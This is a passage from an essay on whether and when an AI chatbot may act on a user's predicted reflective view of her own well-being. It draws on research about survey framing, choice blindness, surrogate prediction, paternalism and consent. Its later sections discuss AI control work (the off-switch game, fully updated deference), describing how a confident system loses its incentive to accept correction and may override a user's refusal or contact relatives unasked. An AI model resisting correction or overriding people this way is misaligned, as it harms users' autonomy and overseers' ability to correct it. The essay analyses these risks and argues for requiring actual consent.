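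Under these conditions the system would leave the young man's guilt and the nurse's anger alone. It would not count the widow's sorrow as harm, though it might count her withdrawal once she had listened to her voicemail. It would tell the contented woman about the evening school. The man with bipolar disorder fails the condition about working judgment, so the system would rely on what he said between episodes instead of what he says this week, and would count his elation as harm. Ms. Bell fails the same condition, but her earlier views conflict with a pleasure she plainly still feels. The conditions don't resolve her case, and a developer would do better to leave it to her daughter than to have a chatbot guess.

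## Asking people and predicting their answers

Once a developer has written down the reflection conditions, the system has to find out what a particular person would say under them. It can ask her or predict her answer.

To ask the widow, the system needs a question, some facts to give her first, and her attention. It gets her answer on that occasion, which may be yes, no or a complaint that the question misses the point. To predict her answer, the system uses records about her, such as her earlier messages, and usually what other people in similar positions have said. It then produces an estimate, such as a 70% chance that she would ratify the judgment that her withdrawal harms her. This *predicted ratification* takes none of her time and can't upset her. A developer can also request it for conditions she has never been in, such as a week of calm thought with all the facts. An estimate would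 have to be accurate before it could stand in for her permission, though even an accurate one might not be able to.

### How much an answer depends on the question

Pollsters have known for decades that small changes to a question change the answers. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a matching sample said that it should forbid them. The order of the questions also matters. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters from abroad should be free to send home the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes when this question came first, and 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether Russia should give American reporters the same freedom.

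A chatbot that checks on the widow faces both problems. She might say no if it asks whether her evenings are bad for her, and also if it asks whether they are good for her. She may be more willing to call her withdrawal harmful just after a question about her old friends. She is sincere each time, but the wording and order of the questions affect what she has in mind when she answers. A system could exploit that by trying different wordings until she says yes.

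Experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that people do not always know their own answer, even after they have given it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the first in 2005 as *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed at once in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when the count included suspicions they voiced later. Some justified their choice by pointing to features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

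A preference between two strangers' faces matters little, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) studied moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. Participants marked on a paper form how far they agreed with general principles and with positions on controversies in the news. When they turned the page, a glued section containing two of the statements came off, exposing versions with the opposite meaning next to the original marks. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

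In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) used a similar trick during a Swedish general election. They changed people's replies on divisive issues to match the opposing political camp and asked them to defend the altered replies. People detected no more than 22% of the altered replies, 92% accepted an overall score computed from them, and some changed how they intended to vote.

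Detection rates vary considerably with the set-up. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the changes to their answers in an experiment on paper and 41% in one on computers. The researchers suggest that plausibility may explain part of the gap. People don't expect a paper form to change, so they conclude that they must have meant what it shows, but they know that computers can malfunction. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes to their answers. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the changes, but 72% of participants missed at least one of three.

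Failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that a person had no opinion. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran the political version in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. People also reported less confidence in the altered replies, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Some trace of the original attitude seems to have survived, which is a reason for a system to ask people how sure they are as well as what they think.

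An endorsement check is most at risk when a system reports a person's views back to her. Suppose the chatbot tells the widow, wrongly, that last week she called her evenings a way of hiding. She might accept this and give reasons for it, and the transcript would then show her endorsing a judgment she had never made. The effect might also outlast the conversation. People often come to like an option more after it has been swapped for the one they chose, according to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, although the earlier evidence they cite covers only the first few seconds after the choice. However, the widow has thought about her husband for months and may be much harder to fool than someone who has just ticked a box.

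### What families guess

Predicting an answer seems to avoid these problems, because nobody asks the person anything. Hospitals have long relied on such predictions. When a coma or advanced dementia leaves a patient unable to decide on treatment, most American states have doctors turn to a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this *substituted judgment*.

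David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In these studies, researchers described a future illness to patients who could still decide, asked whether they would want a treatment such as resuscitation, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answer. Across 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the 95% confidence interval as 63% to 72%. It also reports that surrogates were right 79% of the time in scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% in scenarios about dementia, where the patient would have changed most.

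*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that surrogates the patients had chosen predicted the patients' wishes no better than next of kin did, and that discussing those wishes beforehand didn't help. Doctors predicted them less well than surrogates. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes two small studies in which surrogates predicted better after discussing the patient's preferences or hearing the patient talk about values.

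Even a high score can hide how little a surrogate knows about the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked 200 pairs about a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered yes for everyone would have beaten the families. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

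kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sides would agree if each gave yes and no answers at its usual rate, independently of the other. Here it is about 0.951, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or roughly 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In another stroke scenario, kappa was slightly below zero.

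### Replacing the relative with a model

If most patients want much the same thing, a simple rule might predict their choices as well as a surrogate does. Shalowitz and his co-authors tested one in their 2007 article. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. It used no information about the patient apart from the prognosis. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

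Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to use large surveys to link people's treatment choices to characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion, so that a statistical model could estimate what an incapacitated patient would most likely choose. Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and their colleagues built the first machine-learning version, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing. Their paper, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), reports accuracy of up to 70.6%, about the same as that of surrogates.

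Critics of the original proposal said a prediction from demographic data fails to respect the patient, because it ignores her own reasons for wanting or refusing treatment. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on text written by or about the patient, so that it would answer as she would have.

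The proposal drew more than a dozen published replies. Starke and Jox objected that language models can give inconsistent or even opposite answers depending on the prompt's framing. They also argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding her reasons, which comes from knowing her and her story. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* accepts the concern about demographic prediction but rejects the personalised language model as the remedy and proposes a different AI predictor.

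The objection about framing matters for the endorsement check too, because the wording of the developer's prompt can affect a prediction just as the wording of a question can affect a person's answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that human surrogates are also open to framing, and that only experiments can show whether surrogates or predictors do better. They had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype of their own.

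In support, they cite research in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with an accuracy of about 85%, though this does not mean that it got 85% of the answers right.

### Simulating a named person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again. In the first version of the study, the model matched participants' answers 85% as well as their own answers matched across the two surveys.

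Comparing the model's accuracy with people's own consistency makes sense, because some of anyone's survey answers change within two weeks for no lasting reason. If a participant would have picked another option on a different day, it is unfair to fault the model for missing her first answer. A system could also ask her again instead of predicting her answer, so the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by predicting. Her consistency isn't a strict upper limit on the model's accuracy, though. Someone who says yes on 80% of occasions will repeat her own answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts yes for her will be right 80% of the time.

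Consistency has to be read alongside a second benchmark, the score someone could get while knowing nothing about the individual. Park and colleagues have since revised their study using Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, and now report both. The first column of figures below is theirs, and the other two follow from it.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers right | Share of people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and people's own consistency |
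|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with an open model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the fairest measure of how well a model predicts an individual's answers. Predicting the most common answer for everyone already reaches three quarters of human consistency, and adding a demographic profile improves on that very little. With interviews and surveys, the best models of 2026 close between two thirds and four fifths of the remaining gap. They also need little material, since deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A chatbot with months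 of someone's messages may well have enough to predict that person's answers.

But the participants also played economic games for real money, and there the extra material about how people described themselves did not help the model predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

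Another group of studies is much less favourable. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked over 2,000 people more than 500 questions so that researchers could build a "digital twin" of each person, a language model that answers in that person's place. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the twins reached an accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7% of people's own consistency when asked the same questions again. But when other researchers tried such twins on new studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

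*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how both results can be true. It separates each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. A twin can score well by getting the averages right while missing nearly everything that distinguishes one person from another. In the paper's reconstruction of the original accuracy test, the twins scored 72.65 out of 100, while a rule that gave everyone the average answer scored 75.56. People answering the same questions again scored 81.63.

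They then worked out how much of the deviation anyone could hope to predict. Write a person's deviation as *s* + *e*, where *s* is the part she would repeat and *e* is the part that changes from one occasion to the next. If the changing parts are unrelated to each other and to *s*, the correlation between her two deviations estimates the stable share of the variance:

Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*e*)) = 0.612

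A perfect predictor of *s* would therefore explain 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations, but the twins explained 5.28%. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

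Most of the twins ran on older models than the one Park and colleagues now use, which may account for some of the difference. But in tests on the new studies, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. The subject of the questions probably also matters. The question-specific part that the twins recovered made up 13.4% of the variance on ten public policy questions but only 0.4% on the others. Politics, religion and family are also prominent in the General Social Survey, where the 2026 simulations did well. Models seem to predict an individual's answer best when their records on that person cover something close to the question.

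Whether one's own grief is harmful is a very specific question. The widow's messages are almost entirely about her grief, which should help a model predict her answer. But they record what she remembers and misses about her husband, and may contain nothing about whether she would be better off without these evenings. Even if they do contain the right evidence, the model might fail to use it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and the models became little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 82% right.

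### Answers that nobody has recorded

All these scores compare a prediction with an answer that somebody gave. The endorsement check depends on the answer a person would give if she had the relevant facts, time to think and sound judgment. In most cases she has never given that answer, so there is nothing to compare the prediction with.

People who build predictors for patients have faced a version of this problem. In a blog post for the BMJ, members of a group that set out to build one for resuscitation decisions say they were unsure whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues list four reasons why nobody can confirm a prediction about an incapacitated patient. There may be no record of what she thought. She can't answer now. She may die or never regain the ability to decide. If she does regain it, her answer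 may differ from the one she would have given before, because the illness has changed her.

Unlike a patient in a coma, the widow can be asked what she thinks. But the check requires the view she would reach on reflection, not the answer she gives tonight, and she may never do that reflecting. If she does, her conclusion may depend on how she goes about it, just as the young man's view of his guilt depended on whether he spent his year with the priest or with his friends. A patient in a coma usually had some relevant values beforehand, even if nobody wrote them down, but the widow may have no considered view of her evenings until she forms one.

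People's consistency over two weeks is also the wrong measure for reflective answers. Ahn and colleagues treat any change between two occasions as noise, which is reasonable for a survey of settled attitudes. But if the widow changed her answer after discovering that her voicemail had been full, that change would be what the system was supposed to predict. Such changes are common in medicine. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, 61% of frail older people gave a stable rating of how important extending their lives was to them, compared with at least 80% for each of five other goals. These figures don't distinguish people who had reconsidered from people who were in more pain that week.

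Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still decide, including some who are close to losing that ability. A developer could adapt this by asking volunteers whether, say, their attachment to a chatbot is harming them, giving them the relevant facts and a week to think, and then asking again. The system would have to predict the second answer using only material from before that week.

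Its overall accuracy would be misleading here too. Suppose that 85 of 100 volunteers give the same answer both times. A system that repeated everyone's first answer would score 85% but be wrong about all 15 people who changed their minds. The reflection conditions make a difference only for those 15, so the developer would need to report how many of them the system identified and how many of the other 85 it wrongly predicted would change.

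Even then the experiment would cover only one way of reflecting, using facts the researchers selected. It would also leave out anyone too absorbed in grief, or too certain of being fine, to spend a week examining the question. Some of them would be the people for whom a false no is most dangerous.

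## Consent, and how sure a system must be before it acts

Even if a system correctly predicts that the widow would call her withdrawal harmful, it needs her permission to act on that judgment. She might think that her friendships are hers to repair, that her daughter has enough to worry about, or that she will go back to the choir in the spring. Her permission for one action doesn't cover others. She could welcome a reminder about choir practice but be furious if the chatbot rang her daughter.

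### Actual, advance and hypothetical consent

*Actual consent* is permission a person has given. It counts only if she knows what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse, and she can normally withdraw it. *Advance consent* is actual consent given now for circumstances that may arise later. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature depends on it, because an adult has to name the contact before OpenAI may notify anyone. *Hypothetical consent* is what the person would permit under conditions that don't currently hold, such as being awake, calm or better informed. Surgeons rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious stranger, but they do so because they can't ask him.

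*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) describes a patient whose actual and hypothetical consent seem to conflict. Mr. R., who is 42, falls from a horse, is paralysed from the neck down, and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later he asks to be taken off it. He has no cognitive impairment and is fully able to decide. Two years earlier, however, he had imagined just such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the hospital should refuse his request, because the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

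Ben-Moshe calls this *internal* paternalism because Mr. R. is supposedly mistaken by the standard of his own values. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is false practises *external* paternalism. If a system took a predicted yes from the endorsement check as permission to override what someone wants now, it would be practising internal paternalism. Ben-Moshe thinks this kind is easier to justify, especially if the person could come to accept the standard on reflection. But it is still paternalism, and a patient may resent unwanted treatment just as much even if the doctor explains that the patient's ideal self would have wanted it.

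Ben-Moshe also notes that if Mr. R. could reason his way to accepting the ventilator today, there would probably be no need for paternalism, because the doctors could talk to him and get his actual consent. Likewise, a forecast that the widow would agree after a week's thought is a good reason to raise the subject with her and give her the week, rather than to act before she has had it.

### Why permission matters even when the system is right

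One explanation of why paternalism is wrong is that it restricts people's freedom to do as they like. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) defends another, that the paternalist bypasses the person's rational will and substitutes her own judgment. On this view, the objection holds even if the paternalist is right. If the chatbot contacts the daughter and the widow's life improves, it has still made a decision that was the widow's to make.

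This explains why acting with someone's consent is normally not paternalistic. A person who gives minimally rational consent has made the judgment herself, even if the adviser still believes he knows better. Giving someone reasons is usually not paternalistic either, because it leaves the decision to her. But Cholbi accepts the philosopher George Tsai's point that people can use reasons disrespectfully, for instance by overwhelming someone with them while pressing for a quick answer. A chatbot could easily do this, since it can write forty sensible messages about loneliness in a minute.

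Cholbi also explains why some kinds of interference are worse than others. To run her own life, a person has to see certain options as worth considering, choose among them, and carry out her choice. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could try to keep him from ever learning of alcohol's appeal, or exaggerate its dangers so that he decides against it. If he has already decided not to drink, she could hide an invitation to the pub. Hiding the invitation is objectionable but comparatively minor, since it serves an aim he has already adopted. Exaggerating the dangers is worse because it affects which aim he adopts.

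A chatbot is well placed to interfere with the widow in the deeper ways, though it can't lock her door. If she has decided to be in bed by eleven and it keeps its replies short after half past ten, it interferes at most with how she carries out her plan. If it exaggerates how much loneliness harms the heart, it interferes with her choice. And if it steers every conversation away from her husband until she no longer thinks of talking about him, it has removed an option without her noticing.

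Cholbi regards the objection to paternalism as powerful but not decisive, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it. This could allow a system to intervene in an emergency, but only if someone can say which refusals it may override.

### When a refusal counts for less

Joel Feinberg's account of *soft paternalism*, in *Harm to Self* (1986), gives the best-known answer. It permits others to stop a person from harming himself when his conduct is substantially involuntary, or to stop him briefly to find out whether it is. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the bridge is dangerous and still wants to cross, the bystander must let him go under soft paternalism. Hard paternalism would allow the bystander to stop him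 even then, and Cholbi regards it as generally more objectionable.

The man with bipolar disorder is a good candidate for soft paternalism during an episode, because his elation distorts how he weighs the risks of his restaurant. The widow is not, because although she is sad, she understands what her evenings are like and what she gives up for them. If soft paternalism covered every choice influenced by a strong emotion, it would cover most important choices and no longer differ from hard paternalism.

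Doctors approach the question by testing a patient's *capacity*, the ability to make a particular decision. They typically check whether the patient can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a sliding scale, with stricter tests for more dangerous choices. A doctor can let a confused man refuse a sticking plaster without much questioning, but should question him closely if he refuses surgery for a burst appendix.

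Critics object that a patient could pass the test if she accepts an operation and fail it if she refuses, although she understands the operation equally well in both cases. The test would then partly measure whether she agrees with her doctor. A more defensible version keeps the required ability constant but requires stronger evidence of it when a mistake would be grave. This still serves the sliding scale's purpose of avoiding disastrous errors, without treating a refusal as a sign of incapacity.

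A chatbot that used a sliding scale would be especially prone to that mistake, because it usually has only the person's words to go on. If it believes that withdrawal harms the widow, it may read "leave me alone" as more withdrawal. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes ethical rules for chatbots that address users in a caring voice. One rule guards against this mistake by requiring the system to treat a user's description of her situation as evidence about it, not as a symptom.

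Some psychiatric patients write advance directives while they are well, stating how others should treat them if they lose the capacity to decide. Directives that authorise others to override the patient's later objections are sometimes called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Cholbi cites these contracts to show that force need not be paternalistic if the patient consented to it beforehand.

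The man with bipolar disorder could write a directive in June, between episodes. In it, he could instruct the chatbot to stop helping him with leases and message his sister if he sleeps less than four hours on three nights running, even if he protests. Because he has chosen the trigger, the response and the person, the directive gives far better authority than a model's estimate of what his calmer self would want. Mr. R.'s earlier remark to his wife doesn't have this authority, because he can still decide for himself and has changed his mind.

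A directive can fail because it is hard to establish when it should take effect. On the fourth morning he may insist that he napped in the afternoon, or that he is busy and not ill. A directive therefore works best when other people can check its conditions and someone other than the chatbot confirms that he has lost capacity. The person must also have meant the statement as a directive. If the widow once told her husband "don't ever let me mope", she was making conversation, and a system that found the remark in an old message should not enforce it.

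### Thresholds for acting, asking and leaving alone

Most people will have given neither current nor advance permission for a particular intervention, so a system has to choose between acting unasked, asking, and leaving them alone. One way to choose is to compare expected values. Let *B* be the benefit of help the person wants, *C* the harm of interference she doesn't want, and *k* the burden of asking her, including the interruption and any distress the question causes. Let *p* be the probability that she would ratify the harm judgment. For now, assume that anyone who would ratify it also wants the help, that she answers a question as she would on reflection, and that the system respects her answer.

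If the system acts without asking, it does good with probability *p* and harm with probability 1 − *p*. If it asks first, it helps only the people who say yes, but asking carries a burden of *k* every time.

value of acting = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

value of asking = *pB* − *k*

value of leaving her alone = 0

Acting is better than doing nothing when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* > *k*/*B*. Asking is better than acting when the burden of asking is smaller than the expected harm of the unwanted interference it prevents, which means *k* < (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* < 1 − *k*/*C*.

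If *B* = 10, *C* = 30 and *k* = 1, unwanted interference is three times as bad as wanted help is good, and a question is a small nuisance. A system that couldn't ask should act above a probability of 30/40, or 0.75. A system that can ask should instead leave the widow alone below 0.10, ask her between 0.10 and about 0.97, and act without asking only above that upper figure, its *deference threshold*. At *p* = 0.8, acting has an expected value of 2 and asking has an expected value of 7, so a system that is fairly confident she would say yes still does much better by asking.

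The asking band disappears if asking is too burdensome. The two thresholds meet when *k* = *BC*/(*B* + *C*), which is 7.5 in this example. For any larger *k*, the system should act if its confidence is above 0.75 and otherwise leave her alone.

The numbers are invented, and no developer knows the true ones, but varying them shows how much the right policy depends on the intervention.

| Intervention | *B* | *C* | *k* | Leave alone below | Ask | Act unasked above |
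|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Contacting the widow's daughter | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mentioning a bereavement group | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Never | 0.20 |
| Getting help in a suicidal crisis, where asking loses a tenth of the benefit | 1,000 | 30 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.22 | 0.22 |

Asking permission to mention a bereavement group is pointless, because the question is as intrusive as the suggestion. For the crisis row, the formulas need one more term, *d*, for the share of the benefit that asking may lose. Help may arrive late, or some people who would ratify the action on reflection may deny that anything is wrong. Asking is then worth *p*(1 − *d*)*B* − *k*, and it is better than acting only when *p* < (*C* − *k*)/(*C* + *dB*). If *d* is 0.1 and the benefit is very large, the deference threshold drops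 from 0.97 to 0.22.

Not everyone who would ratify a harm judgment wants the help, as the widow's case shows. Suppose the ratification probability is 0.98, but only 80% of the people who would call their withdrawal harmful would let a chatbot contact a relative. The probability that the help is wanted is then only about 0.78, well inside the asking band. If a developer puts the ratification probability into the formula, the system will therefore too often act without asking, even if that probability is accurate.

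Software designers have compared these options for a long time. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz used LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings, to discuss how automated services could work alongside a user's direct control. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general rule for software that may act without being asked. Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the person needs help. The software should choose the option whose line is highest at its current estimate of that probability, so the thresholds are the points where the lines cross. An unwanted calendar entry does little harm and the user can delete it, but a call to the widow's daughter can't be undone.

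### Fewer questions as prediction improves

Suppose 100 people are in some state, and half of them would ratify the harm judgment and want the help. A system that has only this average assigns everyone a probability of 0.5 and asks all of them. As it gets more information about each person, its estimates move towards 0 or 1. The table uses the thresholds from the first example and assumes that the estimates are *calibrated*, meaning that 95% of the people assigned 0.95 would say yes.

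| Quality of prediction | Estimates for the 100 people | Left alone | Asked | Acted on unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 100 at 0.50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Moderate | 30 at 0.05, 40 at 0.50, 30 at 0.95 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| High | 45 at 0.02, 10 at 0.50, 45 at 0.98 | 45 | 10 | 45 |

With the best predictions, the system asks 10 people and intervenes in the lives of 45 others without asking. About one of those 45 didn't want it. Under the formula, this is an improvement because avoiding 45 questions saves 45 units, while the expected penalty for unwanted interference is 27. For a million people, the same proportions would mean 450,000 interventions without asking, about 9,000 of them unwanted. The other 441,000 people would have agreed if asked.

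Current predictions of individual answers are rarely good enough to justify such confidence, so a well-calibrated system would still ask most people. If an overconfident system predicts a 98% chance of yes for each person in a group where only 80% would say yes, it acts without asking and gains 2 units per person on average, when asking would have gained 7.

Commercial pressure also pushes towards fewer questions, since people dislike interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives AI agents a limited budget of questions and deducts from their score a penalty for taking up the user's attention. The penalty rate represents how much performance the user would give up to avoid that demand on their attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can search for missing information or ask a human. In one worked example, it asks immediately if the penalty for a question is 1.5 units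 or less. It asks only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if the penalty is 60.

This is sensible for office work, but when the missing information is whether the widow wants help, searching for it means reading more of her messages. A developer who treats questions as burdensome therefore gives the system a reason to study her more closely before speaking to her, and that makes the system more likely to conclude that it needn't ask.

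### Deference that depends on uncertainty

Research on AI control contains almost the same problem. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would let a human switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for a human. It wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can bypass her and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. These options correspond to acting unasked, leaving her alone and asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes them similarly, as deciding, doing nothing and deferring.

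Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses what is best for her, the robot never does worse by waiting. If it thinks the action could turn out either way, it does strictly better. Her decision gives it information, because she will stop the action only if the action is bad for her. With a benefit *B* and a cost *C*, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

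Δ = min{*pB*, (1 − *p*)*C*}.

In the first example, Δ is 5 at *p* = 0.5, 0.6 at *p* = 0.98 and zero at *p* = 1. The game assigns no penalty to asking. With a penalty *k*, waiting is worthwhile only when Δ > *k*, which gives exactly the lower and upper thresholds derived above. The thresholds therefore have the same weakness as the game, in that the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain.

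The incentive to defer shrinks faster if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is certain that the widow wants help, but she would wrongly turn it down 5% of the time. If acting is worth 10, waiting for her answer is worth 9.5, even if the question itself has no downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The example is convincing because everyone agrees that toddlers are unreliable judges. A system that classed grieving people as unreliable judges of their own grief would reach the same conclusion about the widow. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the general point that certainty about what a person wants, combined with a belief that she is irrational, weakens the incentive to defer.

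Developers can't solve this just by making the system less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too much uncertainty becomes useless, because it can no longer tell which plans are worth proposing. They also acknowledge that their robot can learn what the human wants only from her. A robot with other sources of information may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. A chatbot with months of someone's messages has such a source.

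*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human and the AI have the same information. An AI never needs to defer if it has all the relevant information, and can always defer if the human has all of it and chooses perfectly. But the paper shows that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less. In the widow's case, neither she nor the chatbot has all the relevant information. She has her own feelings as evidence, and the chatbot has a transcript that she has partly forgotten and statistics about thousands of other widows.

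*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives imperfect orders from a human over many rounds. The robot uses the orders to estimate what she really wants, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the human might care about, this robot served her better than one that always obeyed. But it became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the action she ordered was the best one.

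This result depends on the robot having the right model of her. Milli and colleagues found that when the model leaves out features she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can serve her worse than a blindly obedient robot would. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient, which is the safer error. Suppose a developer's model of well-being includes mood, sleep and contact with friends but leaves out loyalty to the dead. Each time the widow chooses an evening with her husband's letters over the choir, the system will count her choice as a mistake and give less weight to her next refusal.

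"Should Robots Be Obedient?" suggests a test for gaps in a robot's model of what people want. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain a human's orders should nearly always obey the first order, because it has no other evidence yet. If it would disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey until someone finds out what. More generally, the paper advises that robots "err on the side of obedience" while models of people remain imperfect.

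AI safety researchers call the underlying difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine may let people correct it because it calculates that they have information about its proper goal that it lacks. But it can learn this information by observing them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to accept correction. Doubt that no evidence could resolve doesn't change this, because the machine can average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result. If it can predict that it will reach this point, it may already have a reason to avoid correction.

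People want a machine to defer to them in case it has learned the wrong thing about what they want, but a machine that has done so is just as certain as one that has learned correctly. A system that is mistakenly sure of the widow's considered view will interpret "please stop" as the kind of thing a grieving person says. One reply is that researchers should concentrate on making the machine learn correctly, because then it won't need correcting. This is true, but it gives little protection when the learning fails.

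Consent raises a further objection that would hold even if the system had learned correctly. In the off-switch game, the human's choice matters because it is evidence of what is good for her. But if Cholbi is right about paternalism, the widow's answer also determines what others may do to her, and better evidence about what is good for her can't replace it. Similarly, a bank that can predict with 99% accuracy that a customer will approve a transfer still needs her signature.

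### A rule that requires actual consent

The obvious alternative is a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the probability estimate. Under this rule, a system may not take an intrusive step, such as contacting a relative, unless the person has given current or advance permission for it. The system can still use predictions to decide whether to raise the matter and how to phrase the question, but it may not treat any prediction, however confident, as permission.

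Following the rule loses little when asking is easy, because acting without asking can beat asking by at most *k*, the burden of one question. In the last row of the table about prediction, a system that asked the 45 people it would otherwise have acted on would score 436 units in total instead of 454, a loss of about 4%. In exchange, nobody faces an intervention they have refused or never heard about. The rule also doesn't weaken as models improve, and outsiders can check whether a system has followed it, because permission leaves a record, unlike an estimate of someone's reflective view.

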